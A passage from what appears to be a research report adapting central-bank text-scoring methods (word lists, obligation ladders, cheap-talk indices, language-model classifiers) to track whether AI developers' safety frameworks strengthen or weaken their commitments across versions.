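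The method would be hard to apply to AI developers. Financial journalists have used "hawkish" and "dovish" in a consistent sense for years, and they write thousands of sentences about each Federal Reserve meeting. Revisions to safety frameworks get much less coverage, and reporters have no settled pair of words for them. A researcher could search for "strengthened" and "weakened", but would then be measuring commentators' opinions. If they relied on the developer's announcement, the score would partly reflect the developer's own description of its revision.

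Siklos (2019), in *US monetary policy since the 1950s and the changing content*, used Wordscores, a program that scores documents by comparing their content with a benchmark document chosen by the researcher instead of a list of words. Siklos applied Wordscores and a program that measures tone to Federal Reserve minutes from 1952 to 2013. The scores were related to economic growth and to changes in the bank's main interest rate, but not to inflation. Siklos also found that a document's apparent hawkishness depends on whether the researcher measures it against a benchmark. A researcher could use Anthropic's 2023 policy as a benchmark for strictness, but a later version might seem less strict only because the company had renamed its safety levels.

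### Four lists compared

Rutkowska and Szyszko tested how much the choice of list matters. They wrote one purely hawkish and one purely dovish announcement, had a monetary policy expert check them, and scored both with four existing lists on a scale from −1 to +1:

| Type of list | Source of the words | Hawkish text | Dovish text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Online product reviews | 0.14 | −0.40 |
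| Financial | US company reports | 0.25 | −0.43 |
| Monetary policy, single words | Speeches by ECB officials | 0.85 | −0.11 |
| Monetary policy, word pairs | Swedish central bank documents (Apel and Grimaldi) | 0.67 | −0.38 |

All four lists gave both texts the right sign, but the scores for the hawkish text ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. A score of 0.25 might therefore indicate an extremely hawkish text on one list and a mildly hawkish one on another.

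Agreement was worse on real documents. Rutkowska and Szyszko scored about 2,000 announcements from 15 central banks, including those of Poland, Sweden and the UK. Averaged across the banks, two lists gave the same sign to 34% to 57% of announcements, depending on the pair. Two coin tosses would match half the time. Part of the disagreement could come from some lists leaning towards negative scores, which would matter less for measuring changes. But the lists agreed on the direction of change between announcements only 45% to 60% of the time.

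Rutkowska and Szyszko nevertheless conclude that the four lists give different but consistent results and are all usable. The agreement rates are hard to reconcile with "consistent". Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend using more than one list, and they prefer word pairs because single words don't work for terms such as unemployment.

A list can also become less accurate over time. Apel and colleagues cite research showing that the single-word list in the table became worse at predicting the ECB's decisions after mid-2011.

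Word lists made for one subject can fail badly on another. The ECB list includes "delay" among its dovish words, presumably because delays are bad news for an economy, but in a safety framework, delaying a release is usually the cautious choice. The list also contains "ris*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, to capture "rise" and "rising". A program that applied this literally to a safety framework would also count every "risk" as hawkish.

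### A trial list for safety frameworks

An index for AI developers therefore needs its own vocabulary. The closest equivalent of hawkish language is restraint: terms for stopping, withholding or setting conditions on a model. The opposite is latitude: terms for going ahead, changing the rules or responding to competitors. An illustrative list could follow Apel and Grimaldi in requiring a second term for most entries:

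| Direction | Word | Second term required nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | pause, halt, delay | training, development, deployment or release |
| Restraint | withhold | model or weights |
| Restraint | require | "before deployment" or "before release" |
| Latitude | adjust, relax | threshold, safeguard or requirement |
| Latitude | proceed, continue | training, development, deployment or release |
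| Latitude | competitor | none |

The second term must be in the same sentence as the first, with no more than seven words between them. Other forms of a word, such as "pausing", also count. The score is the number of restraint terms minus the number of latitude terms, divided by the total number of both.

The first invented passage is fairly strict:

> "We will pause training if a model reaches the threshold. We will withhold the model until its safeguards pass testing, and we require an outside review before deployment. We may adjust the threshold as the science develops."

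The text has three restraint terms ("pause training", "withhold the model" and "require … before deployment") and one latitude term ("adjust the threshold"), so its score is (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = +0.50.

The second is more permissive:

> "If a competitor releases a similar model, we may adjust our safeguards and proceed with deployment. We may continue training while we review the results, and we may delay release if we find serious risks."

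This passage has one restraint term ("delay release") and four latitude terms ("competitor", "adjust our safeguards", "proceed with deployment" and "continue training"). The score is (1 − 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = −0.60.

Most readers would put the passages in the same order, but this is weak evidence for the list because the passages use exactly the words it contains.

### Negation and conditions

A developer might promise restraint more naturally by writing, "We will not proceed with deployment until our safeguards pass testing." The only match is "proceed with deployment", so the sentence scores −1, the most permissive score possible. Mistakes like this would be common, because developers often express restraint by saying what they will not do. In the Seoul summit pledge, for example, companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks were too high.

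Lucca and Trebbi handled negation in their news score by excluding phrases such as "not hawkish" and counting "not dovish" as hawkish. Reversing a directly negated term in the same way would change the sentence's score from −1 to +1. But a program that looks only for "not" beside the term would miss the negation in "Under no circumstances will we proceed with deployment". Rutkowska and Szyszko point out that word lists are also poor at handling words that weaken a statement, such as "barely". On the trial list, "We will briefly pause training" gets the same score as a promise to stop indefinitely.

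Mentions of competitors cause a different error. "We will not relax our safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model" is a firm promise. The negation rule counts "not relax our safeguards" as restraint, but "competitor" still counts as latitude, so the score is zero.

Conditions are a bigger problem for safety frameworks, because most of their important commitments depend on them. Compare two versions of an invented commitment:

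> Earlier version: "We will pause training if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon."
>
> Later version: "We will pause training if a model has helped a novice make a biological weapon."

Both versions score +1 because they contain "pause training". But the developer would act on evidence of a dangerous ability under the earlier version, while under the later one it could wait until someone had used the model to make a weapon. A word list can identify what the developer says it will do, but not when it would have to do it. The trial list also scores "will pause" and "may pause" the same, so it would need a separate score for how binding the commitment is.

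The trial list would also miss Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", because neither phrase contains a word from the table's second column. A researcher could add "not release" as a restraint term and "deploy" as a latitude term. But developers use "deploy" throughout their frameworks, often in sentences that restrict deployment, so the addition would probably create more errors than it removed.

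### The effect of document length

Dividing by the number of matched terms makes documents of different lengths comparable, but it makes scores unstable when there are few matches. If a short framework has three restraint terms and one latitude term, deleting one restraint term lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.33. A longer framework with 30 restraint terms and 10 latitude terms also starts at 0.50, but the same deletion lowers its score only to 0.49.

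Rutkowska and Szyszko encountered this problem with Romania's central bank. Its early announcements were short and contained few listed words, so their scores jumped between extremes. The scores became steadier when the bank began publishing longer announcements.

Dividing by the total number of words instead would make the score depend on the framework's length. A developer that doubled the length by adding background material would halve its score without changing any commitment. Neither formula corrects for repetition. If a developer promises to pause training in the main text and repeats the promise in a summary, one commitment adds two restraint terms to the count.

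A researcher can limit these problems by scoring only the sentences that qualify as commitments under rules like Zhu's, and by publishing the number of matches with every score. Removing duplicates would also help, but a researcher who takes all these steps has already done much of the work of tracing commitments by hand.

### Optimism is not restraint

An existing list of positive and negative words would be easier to use, but it would measure sentiment rather than direction. The Bundesbank's *Monetary policy communication according to artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that positive sentiment and dovishness are different scales. The statement "price pressures are rising" is always hawkish, but it is good news if inflation is below the central bank's target and bad news if inflation is above it.

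The same distinction applies to AI developers' statements. "Our safeguards have performed extremely well, so we will relax our requirements" is cheerful and permissive, while "Our latest model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, so we will delay its release" is alarming and restrictive. A general word list would probably score the first sentence as more positive. It would also tend to score a framework lower for describing dangers in more detail, because words such as "catastrophic" and "harm" are negative in ordinary use.

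Counting how often a developer mentions safety would not solve the problem either. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted keywords in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They describe a five-fold spike in safety language in 2023 and 2024. Their yearly counts for "safe" and related words rose even more, from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. These are raw totals, so part of the increase may reflect a larger volume of text.

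OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. Zhu traced that revision and found far more weakened commitments than strengthened ones. An index based on mentions of safety would therefore have shown a large improvement in the period before OpenAI published a framework with mostly looser commitments. The comparison shows that mentions of safety can increase while commitments weaken. It does not show that talking about safety leads to weaker commitments, because it covers only one company, whose website articles serve a different purpose from its framework.

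Some of the additional mentions had little to do with promises. Wilfley and colleagues found that by 2023 and 2024 "safety" often appeared in organisational phrases, including the name of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so the count rose each time the company named the committee.

Their figures for "policy" show that word counts can mislead when a word's meaning changes. OpenAI's articles used it 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year, although the company published far less about governance then than it did later. Most of those mentions came from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, in which a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The trial list has a similar weakness, since it would count "continue training" as latitude even in a sentence like "We will continue training our staff to protect model weights". Before relying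 on a score, a researcher should read a sample of the matched sentences to see how often such errors occur.

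## Scoring hedging, obligation and precision

The trial word list for safety frameworks gave "will pause" and "may pause" the same score. Counting hedges would separate them, but people use "hedging" for at least three different things. A writer may be unsure of the facts, may avoid making a firm promise, or may leave it unclear what the promise is. Three invented sentences show that each can occur without the others:

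> A: "It is uncertain whether the model could help build a weapon, so we will delay its release until an outside laboratory has tested it."
>
> B: "We may delay release if the model answers more than half of the test questions correctly."
>
> C: "We will take appropriate action if the dangers become serious."

In sentence A, the developer admits doubt about the model but makes a firm and fairly exact promise. Sentence B describes the test exactly but doesn't commit the developer to anything. Sentence C has a firm verb, but nobody could show that the developer had broken the promise.

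### Uncertainty about the world

Many text studies in finance use the word lists that Loughran and McDonald built from US companies' annual reports in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011). Their uncertainty list has nearly 300 words. They also made short lists of strong modal words, including "must", "will" and "always", and weak modal words, including "may", "could" and "possibly". Researchers usually divide the number of matches by the length of the document.

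The uncertainty list also contains common weak modal words, so it does not separate doubt about facts from weak promises. Sentence A has two uncertainty words ("uncertain" and "could"), B has one ("may") and C has none. A researcher who used the count to measure the strength of a developer's commitments would rank the three sentences in almost the wrong order. "Risk" is on the list too, so Anthropic's count would rise each time it mentioned one of its "Risk Reports".

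Economists who study central banks have tried to be more specific about who is uncertain, and about what. *Central Bank Communication of Uncertainty* (Fadda, Hanifi and colleagues) cites Loughran and McDonald's lists and two studies that use other methods. *Monetary Policy Uncertainty* (Husted, Rogers and Sun, 2020) measured the public's uncertainty about the Federal Reserve from newspaper articles. *Policymakers' Uncertainty* (Cieslak, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) measured policymakers' own uncertainty from records of the Federal Reserve's private deliberations. When policymakers expressed more uncertainty about inflation, they tended to favour a more hawkish policy than their economic forecasts could explain.

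Doubt can also make an AI developer more careful. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It had therefore committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A hedge count would score Anthropic's doubt as a weakness, even though it led to an additional duty.

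In a safety framework, uncertainty words are worth counting as hedging only in sentences about models, tests and threats. When they appear in a sentence about what the developer will do, they belong in the obligation score.

### The obligation ladder

Zhu ranks the strength of commitments on a ladder with four rungs. The scores in this table are an addition, for use in the examples below:

| Score | Wording |
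|---|---|
| 4 | must, will, commit to, or a practice described in the present tense |
| 3 | intend to, aim to, expect to |
| 2 | may, could, consider |
| 1 | recommend, encourage |

"We test every model before release" is on the top rung because the present tense in a policy document describes a standing practice. Some common wording doesn't fit any rung. xAI's framework of February 2025 used "would" for its commitments, and a later version included "We plan to add additional thresholds". A coder has to decide which rungs "would" and "plan to" belong on, and should record the decision.

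The scores rank commitments by strength, but the steps between scores are not necessarily equal. Moving from "will" to "intend to" may be a larger or smaller change than moving from "intend to" to "may", so an average can mislead. An average can also hide a weak commitment. A framework with nine commitments at 4 and one at 2 averages 3.8, which looks firm even if the one at 2 is the promise to pause. It is safer to report how many commitments moved up or down, and to name the important ones.

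The ladder works well when a developer simply replaces one verb with another. Stelling and colleagues found several replacements like this in xAI's August 2025 revision. In February the company had committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in August it wrote only that "we may notify" them. The August offer to share material with outsiders also began "As necessities dictate, we may also provide".

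Other discretionary phrases are harder to place. "May consider", which Stelling and colleagues found in commitments to pause, combines two expressions from the same rung, and a developer that uses it has not even promised to think about pausing. "As appropriate" is not on the ladder. "We will pause development as appropriate" would score 4, even though it leaves the developer to decide whether to pause. Such phrases are better scored as conditions.

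The surrounding sentence can also reverse the meaning of a verb. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may deploy or store a model" if the model met either of two safety criteria. Here "may" grants permission, and the sentence implies that Anthropic will not deploy a model that meets neither. Conversely, "will" can appear in a phrase that promises nothing. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises that if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it "will not necessarily delay" development and deployment.

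A statement elsewhere in the document can weaken a whole group of commitments. In version 3.4, Anthropic lists security projects that it "will" complete and sets out its plans more fully in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. But the introduction calls the Roadmap's goals "not hard commitments". A coder who reads one sentence at a time would give those goals the top score.

### Changes that leave the verb alone

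Scoring the verbs perfectly would still miss most of Zhu's material changes, which concern scope, actor or consequence. For example, Microsoft used to promise that every six months it would explicitly discuss how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed the interval to "at least every twelve months". Both versions use "will" and give a number, but Microsoft can now wait twice as long.

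A footnote in OpenAI's second framework covers models that the company makes by compressing or adapting an existing one. If the original was below the "High" risk threshold, these versions "will" ordinarily need no additional safety measures. "Will" is at the top of the obligation scale, but the sentence creates an exemption, and Zhu coded it as a weakening.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would oversee decisions. Version 3.0 replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The company may have kept the same councils, but an outsider checking whether the right people approved a release no longer has named councils to ask about.

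### Precision and cheap talk

Political scientists faced a similar problem with international agreements, which can be binding but vague, or exact but voluntary. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound. Precision is how clearly the rules define the conduct they require, allow or forbid. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given others to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently.

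Most safety frameworks involve little delegation. Anthropic's policy leaves its interpretation to the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's Risk Reports. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

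Precision is also low. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% for defining their risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. Developers tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them.

Researchers who study companies' climate promises have turned precision into an index. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk*, trained a language model to find passages in annual reports that contain climate commitments and to classify each as specific or non-specific. They then calculated:

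> cheap talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

The cheap talk index runs from 0 (every commitment is specific) to 1 (none is). Bingler and colleagues applied it to 14,584 annual reports that large companies in developed countries published between 2010 and 2020. Companies that investors had targeted in a climate campaign scored lower, while companies that had voluntarily endorsed climate disclosure scored higher. Higher scores were also associated with more negative news coverage and faster growth in emissions. These are correlations, but they give some reason to think that we can learn something about a company from how vague its public promises are.

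The index would be easy to apply to safety frameworks, since Zhu's rules already identify the commitments. However, a developer could improve its score by adding specific commitments without making its vague ones any clearer. Suppose a framework has 40 commitments, of which 10 are non-specific, for a score of 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. If the developer adds 20 specific commitments about version numbers and publication dates, the score improves to 10 ÷ 60 = 0.17, although its rule for withholding a dangerous model may be as vague as before. Calculating the index separately for thresholds, safeguards and consequences would make this problem easier to notice. The index also ignores obligation, so sentence B would count as specific because it contains an exact test, even though it uses "may".

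### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Numbers are the easiest kind of precision to check. Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their triggers and thresholds. Changes to triggers and thresholds account for 69 of the 480 material changes in the twelve main pairs.

Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerated AI research originally included a comparison with 2020 to 2024 and the example "e.g. 2x". A later version replaced both with "historical rates", which could mean almost any period. The earlier version also covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the later one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so, so the threshold no longer applies to an ability that nobody has yet exploited.

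Under Zhu's rules, anything introduced by "e.g." is only an illustration, so a critic could argue that dropping "2x" did not matter. The other two edits are harder to dismiss, because the comparison period and the word "can" were part of the threshold itself. The verb-based score does not change, because neither version contains a verb that binds Google DeepMind to anything. Both versions only define a threshold, and its strength depends on the commitments that refer to it.

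xAI removed a number in June 2026. Its previous framework accepted a system for deployment if it had a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The new text has xAI applying acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies, "incorporating a margin of security". Both versions are in the present tense and score 4 for obligation. The new rule is broader, because it covers every identified risk instead of one test result, but it contains no figure that an outsider could compare with a result.

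The old limit was precise but not strict, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have met it. A precision score should therefore never replace a judgement about whether the threshold is sensible.

Naver once aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, but later replaced this rule with assessments before and after launch. Anthropic's version 2.2 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency. Version 3.0 dropped this trigger, and the nearest replacement is a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, an interval that depends on time rather than on changes in the model.

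Developers sometimes add numbers too. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times since February 2026, and version 3.4 gives a worked example. If AI normally advances by a factor of 9 in a year (3 from more computing power and 3 from better algorithms), doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' advance into one, or 9 × 9 = 81. The same revision specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The change, which Anthropic presented as a clarification of what it had meant, made the definition more exact and ruled out one way of reaching the threshold.

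### Anthropic's pause commitment, version by version

The commitment that has attracted the most attention is Anthropic's promise to stop if its safety measures fall behind its models. The wording, most of it from Zhu's appendix, has gone through these stages:

- **Version 1.0 (September 2023).** "We commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow the safety procedures for the level concerned.
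- **Version 2.0 (October 2024).** If a model requires the safeguards known as ASL-3 and Anthropic cannot introduce them straight away, it "will act promptly to reduce interim risk" to an acceptable level in the meantime. Two executives may approve faster or simpler measures that give the same level of assurance.
- **Version 2.2 (May 2025).** If a model in training is at least as capable as one that requires ASL-3 security, "we will pause training" until that security is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient.
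- **Version 3.0 (February 2026).** If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", unless it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

The passages from versions 2.0 and 2.2 are different rules, and both were probably in force throughout, since Anthropic's changelog records no change to either between the two versions. Zhu reads the first revision as replacing "pause" with "act promptly". That is true of the general promise, but a narrower duty to pause training seems to have remained.

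Each passage can have three scores, for obligation, precision and hedging. The obligation score is the passage's place on the ladder. The precision score gives one point each for a clear trigger, a clear action and a clear end. The hedging score counts the conditions that must all hold before Anthropic has to act, so a higher score means a narrower duty.

| Version | Obligation | Precision | Conditions |
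|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Version 1.0 loses a point for its action because "and/or" lets Anthropic choose between pausing training and delaying release. It applies when a model reaches a new level and Anthropic cannot follow the procedures for that level. Version 2.0 has equivalent conditions and loses a point because almost anything could count as acting promptly. The passage in version 2.2 has a clear trigger, action and end. It applies only if an existing model requires ASL-3 security, the security is not yet in place, and the model in training is at least as capable.

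Version 3.0 gets no points for precision. Its trigger is a highly capable model combined with "clear evidence" about what competitors will "soon" develop. Its action is a delay "as needed", which ends when there is a "strong argument" that the risk is contained or when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The obligation score is 4 for every version. Tracking only the verbs would therefore show no change in the commitment over more than two years, although Zhu coded both major revisions as weakening it. The result depends partly on how obligation is defined. Abbott and colleagues treat escape clauses and contingent promises as lower obligation, so version 3.0 would score below the others under their definition.

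The passage in version 2.2 is the most precise of the four, but it is also narrower than the promise in version 1.0. The scores for precision and conditions therefore suggest opposite changes in the commitment's strength, and neither is wrong. No score changes between versions 1.0 and 2.0, even though the promise to pause became a promise to reduce risk. A coder would notice this change only by asking what the developer must do. The precision scores are also debatable. A more generous reader could accept "pause and/or delay" as a clear action, which would raise version 1.0 to 3 and make version 2.0 look less precise by comparison.

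Some relevant conditions appear outside the scored passages. Stelling and colleagues quote an earlier Anthropic provision under which the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent ones. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post published with version 3.0, also says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Counting this as a condition would raise the scores for the earlier versions and make the change in 2026 look smaller.

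A commitment can also change when the terms it refers to change. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. This made the security standard easier to meet, so a pause in training would have been easier to avoid or end, although the sentence about pausing stayed the same.

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026. The wording of the delay clause is unchanged from version 3.0, so it gets the same scores. But Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automated AI research, which it revised in versions 3.1 and 3.4. In version 3.1, it also added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the current text has it "strongly consider" doing so. "Strongly" is one of Loughran and McDonald's strong modal words, while "consider" scores 2 on Zhu's ladder.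 The ladder is more accurate here, because a company is free to pause even without a policy that says so.

The policy's second rule applies when every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match those measures, and delay if it cannot. Neither rule requires a delay when a less careful competitor is close behind, the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for abandoning a unilateral promise.

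The first condition of the delay clause may already hold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a share-offering document on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the delay clause covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If the condition holds, whether Anthropic has to delay anything depends mainly on its view of its competitors and of its own safety arguments.

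### When vagueness is honest

Developers can reasonably defend loose wording on the grounds that nobody yet knows enough to be exact. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. It found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and now asks what a convincing safety argument would have to establish. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument.

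Anthropic's first year under its policy suggests that a developer can have good reason to make a commitment less precise. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several occasions on which it had not followed the letter of version 1.0. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In one domain, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned, because its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. The sixfold figure had looked like a strong commitment, but Anthropic did not know how to meet it, so removing it made the policy more honest as well as less precise.

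Exact definitions do not necessarily settle disputes either. Anthropic had already revised its threshold for automated AI research repeatedly when METR, an outside evaluator, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to extensive non-public data, so the disagreement was not simply due to an outsider's lack of information.

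Honest uncertainty would also produce roughly this pattern of vagueness across topics. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion, the total was 74% for measures that protect a model from theft and 40% for safeguards against misuse. They suggest that security teams can borrow established practices from cybersecurity, while developers are still working out how to make deployed models safe.

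But this defence covers only some of the changes. A developer may not know which test would reveal a dangerous ability or how large a safety buffer should be, but it does know which of its councils approves a release, how often it reviews its framework, and whether it intends to tell the police about an emergency. Unsettled science therefore does not make Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance function", Microsoft's longer review interval or xAI's "may notify" more accurate. There may be other good reasons for these changes, such as a reorganisation or legal advice, but the developers would have to give those reasons.

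Stelling and colleagues argue that the right amount of flexibility depends on a framework's purpose. Vague and changeable commitments may suit a framework that is mainly a tool for learning how to manage new risks, but they leave regulators and the public little to check if the framework is meant to let them hold the company to it. A developer can serve both purposes to some extent by stating exactly what it will do while it is unsure. For example, a developer can commit to "If we cannot determine whether a model has crossed the threshold within 30 days, we will treat it as if it has" without knowing which tests will work, and this commitment would score well for both obligation and precision.

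## Using language models to read and score the texts

Word lists often misclassify sentences that contain negations or conditions. Language models make fewer of these mistakes because they process the whole sentence, and many economists who study central banks now use them to classify sentences. But a model's mistakes are harder to find, because researchers can't check it by reading it as they would a word list. They have to compare its answers with those of people who know the subject.

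### From labelled sentences to a score

People first label a sample of sentences by hand. The researcher then uses the labels to train a model, or writes a prompt with labeling instructions for a general chat model. The model classifies the remaining sentences, and a formula combines the results into a score for each document.

Shah, Paturi and Chava (2023), in *Trillion Dollar Words*, studied the Federal Reserve's minutes, speeches and press conferences from 1996 to 2022. They filtered out irrelevant sentences with a keyword list, then sampled up to five of the rest from each document. Because the Federal Reserve often softens a hawkish clause with a dovish one, they split sentences at words such as "but" and "however". This left 2,480 sentences to label. Two people independently marked each one as hawkish, dovish or neutral, using a written guide, and agreed on 91% of them.

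The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of sentences labelled hawkish that really are hawkish with the share of all hawkish sentences that the model finds, and does the same for the other labels. A word rule that reversed its answer after phrases such as "did not" scored about 0.50. ChatGPT-3.5, with a prompt but no examples, scored 0.59. The best result, 0.72, came from RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model that the researchers trained on their labels. They then used it to score whole documents:

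> hawkishness = (hawkish sentences − dovish sentences) ÷ all relevant sentences

Neutral sentences pull this score towards zero, whereas most word-list indices ignore them.

The type of document a model is trained on also affects its accuracy. When the researchers trained the model on minutes and press conferences and tested it on speeches, its F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.72 when they trained it on speeches. A model trained on AI developers' blog posts would probably lose some accuracy on their safety frameworks too.

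Few developers have published enough text to train a model on their documents alone, but pooling documents from several developers may help. For *Words That Unite The World*, Shah, Sukhani and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,000 sentences from each of 25 central banks and found that a model trained on all the banks together did significantly better than one trained on a single bank. They labelled each sentence separately for policy stance, for whether it concerned the future, and for uncertainty. Stance, which matters most for measuring drift because it captures direction, was the hardest to classify, with a best F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.87 for time and 0.85 for uncertainty.

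### Specialised models and general ones

In *CB-LMs*, a Bank for International Settlements study, Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model needs specialist knowledge. They further trained two small general models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 37,037 research papers and 18,345 speeches about central banking. They then hid one word in each of 100 expressions such as "Bretton Woods system". The retrained models supplied about 90 of the missing words, compared with 60 for the original RoBERTa and 53 for the original BERT.

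The benefit was much smaller for classifying policy stance. The researchers trained each model on 80% of 1,243 hand-labelled sentences from Federal Reserve statements and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 30 different splits. The best retrained model classified about 84% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 81% for ordinary RoBERTa. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 56% without training and 88% with it, although the researchers tested the chat models on only one split.

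General models did better on longer texts. Gambacorta and colleagues also collected 237 summaries of US monetary policy news, which averaged five sentences each. ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3 70B classified about 80% of them correctly with no extra training, compared with 65% for the best specialised model. This result is probably the more relevant one for safety frameworks, where a commitment can depend on a definition or exception several pages away.

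The meaning of a sentence can also depend on events outside the document. *LabelFusion-TS* (2026) gives the example of "the Committee will act as appropriate", which readers interpret differently depending on whether interest rates have been rising or falling. Similarly, "we will respond appropriately" means more from a developer that has just delayed a release than from one that has never delayed one.

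In *Ornithologist*, a Reserve Bank of Australia working paper, Jones (2025) tried to make a model's reasoning easier to check by writing a decision tree for each of 66 topics. The tree for employment, for example, includes questions about whether the labour market seems tight or slack and whether the text describes inflation as a risk. The model must choose from a fixed list of answers at each step, which keeps it within the tree, though it may still choose wrongly.

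Jones then read 100 randomly chosen paragraphs and compared the system's answers with a human judgement. In choosing between hawkish, dovish and neutral, the system was right 65% of the time with one small model, Llama 3.2, and 54% with another, Phi 3.5 mini. Always guessing the most common label would have been right 38% of the time. Jones attributes some of the errors to the models' small size, but also found that many paragraphs had no obvious answer.

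Decision trees would suit safety frameworks because rules like Zhu's are already a series of questions. A tree could branch on whether the developer is the subject of the sentence, whether the sentence has a counterpart in the later version, and whether the trigger has changed. A reader who disagreed with a rule could edit it and rerun the analysis.

*From Text to Quantified Insights* (Silva, Moriya and Veyrune, 2025), from the International Monetary Fund, is the largest study of this kind. It classified about 21 million sentences in 74,882 documents, dating back to 1884, from 169 central banks. Its model labels each sentence by topic, intended audience, time orientation (forward- or backward-looking) and tone. The five tones are hawkish, dovish, neutral, "risk-highlighting" and "confidence-building", so a warning about the economy does not automatically count as dovish.

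They trained the model on 840 sentences, of which a chat model wrote 240, experts wrote 240 and 360 came from real documents. They kept another 360 real sentences for testing:

| What the model had to identify | IMF model | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 69% | 73% |
| Forward- or backward-looking | 92% | 83% |
| Audience | 71% | 51% |
| Tone | 70% | 70% |

ChatGPT-4o and the IMF model had equal overall scores for tone, but ChatGPT-4o did well on common tones and worse on rare ones. When every tone counted equally, its F1 score was 0.42, against 0.59 for the IMF model. A classifier with the same weakness could miss the few sentences in a framework where a developer states when it will stop. The IMF model's scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 360 sentences to choose between versions of the model.

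All the chat models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. But researchers can only measure accuracy against human labels, and two careful people using the same guide disagreed on about one sentence in eleven.

### Three scores for a Brazilian statement

A single tone score can hide what a central bank has said about its next move. *Reading Copom's Tone* (de Macedo Santos, 2026) used a language model to score tone, guidance and uncertainty separately in 80 statements by the committee that sets Brazil's interest rate.

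For tone, the model labels each sentence as hawkish, dovish, neutral or irrelevant. It also picks out hawkish and dovish phrases and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 for intensity. The formula multiplies the number of hawkish sentences by the average weight of the hawkish phrases, and does the same for the dovish ones:

> tone = (hawkish weight × hawkish sentences − dovish weight × dovish sentences) ÷ (hawkish + dovish + neutral sentences)

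The statement of 5 August 2026 had eight hawkish, two dovish and nine neutral sentences. Without weights, its score would be (8 − 2) ÷ 19 = 0.316, but the published score is 0.232. If the hawkish and dovish weights were equal, each would have to be about 0.73. If the dovish weight matched its ten-year average of 0.59, the hawkish weight would be about 0.70.

The lower figure does not mean that the weighting revealed a milder statement. The weights are never above 1, so they usually pull scores towards zero, as they did for these four statements:

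| Statement | Hawkish | Dovish | Neutral | Unweighted | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2017 | 2 | 9 | 2 | −0.538 | −0.357 |
| 26 July 2017 | 0 | 7 | 6 | −0.538 | −0.300 |
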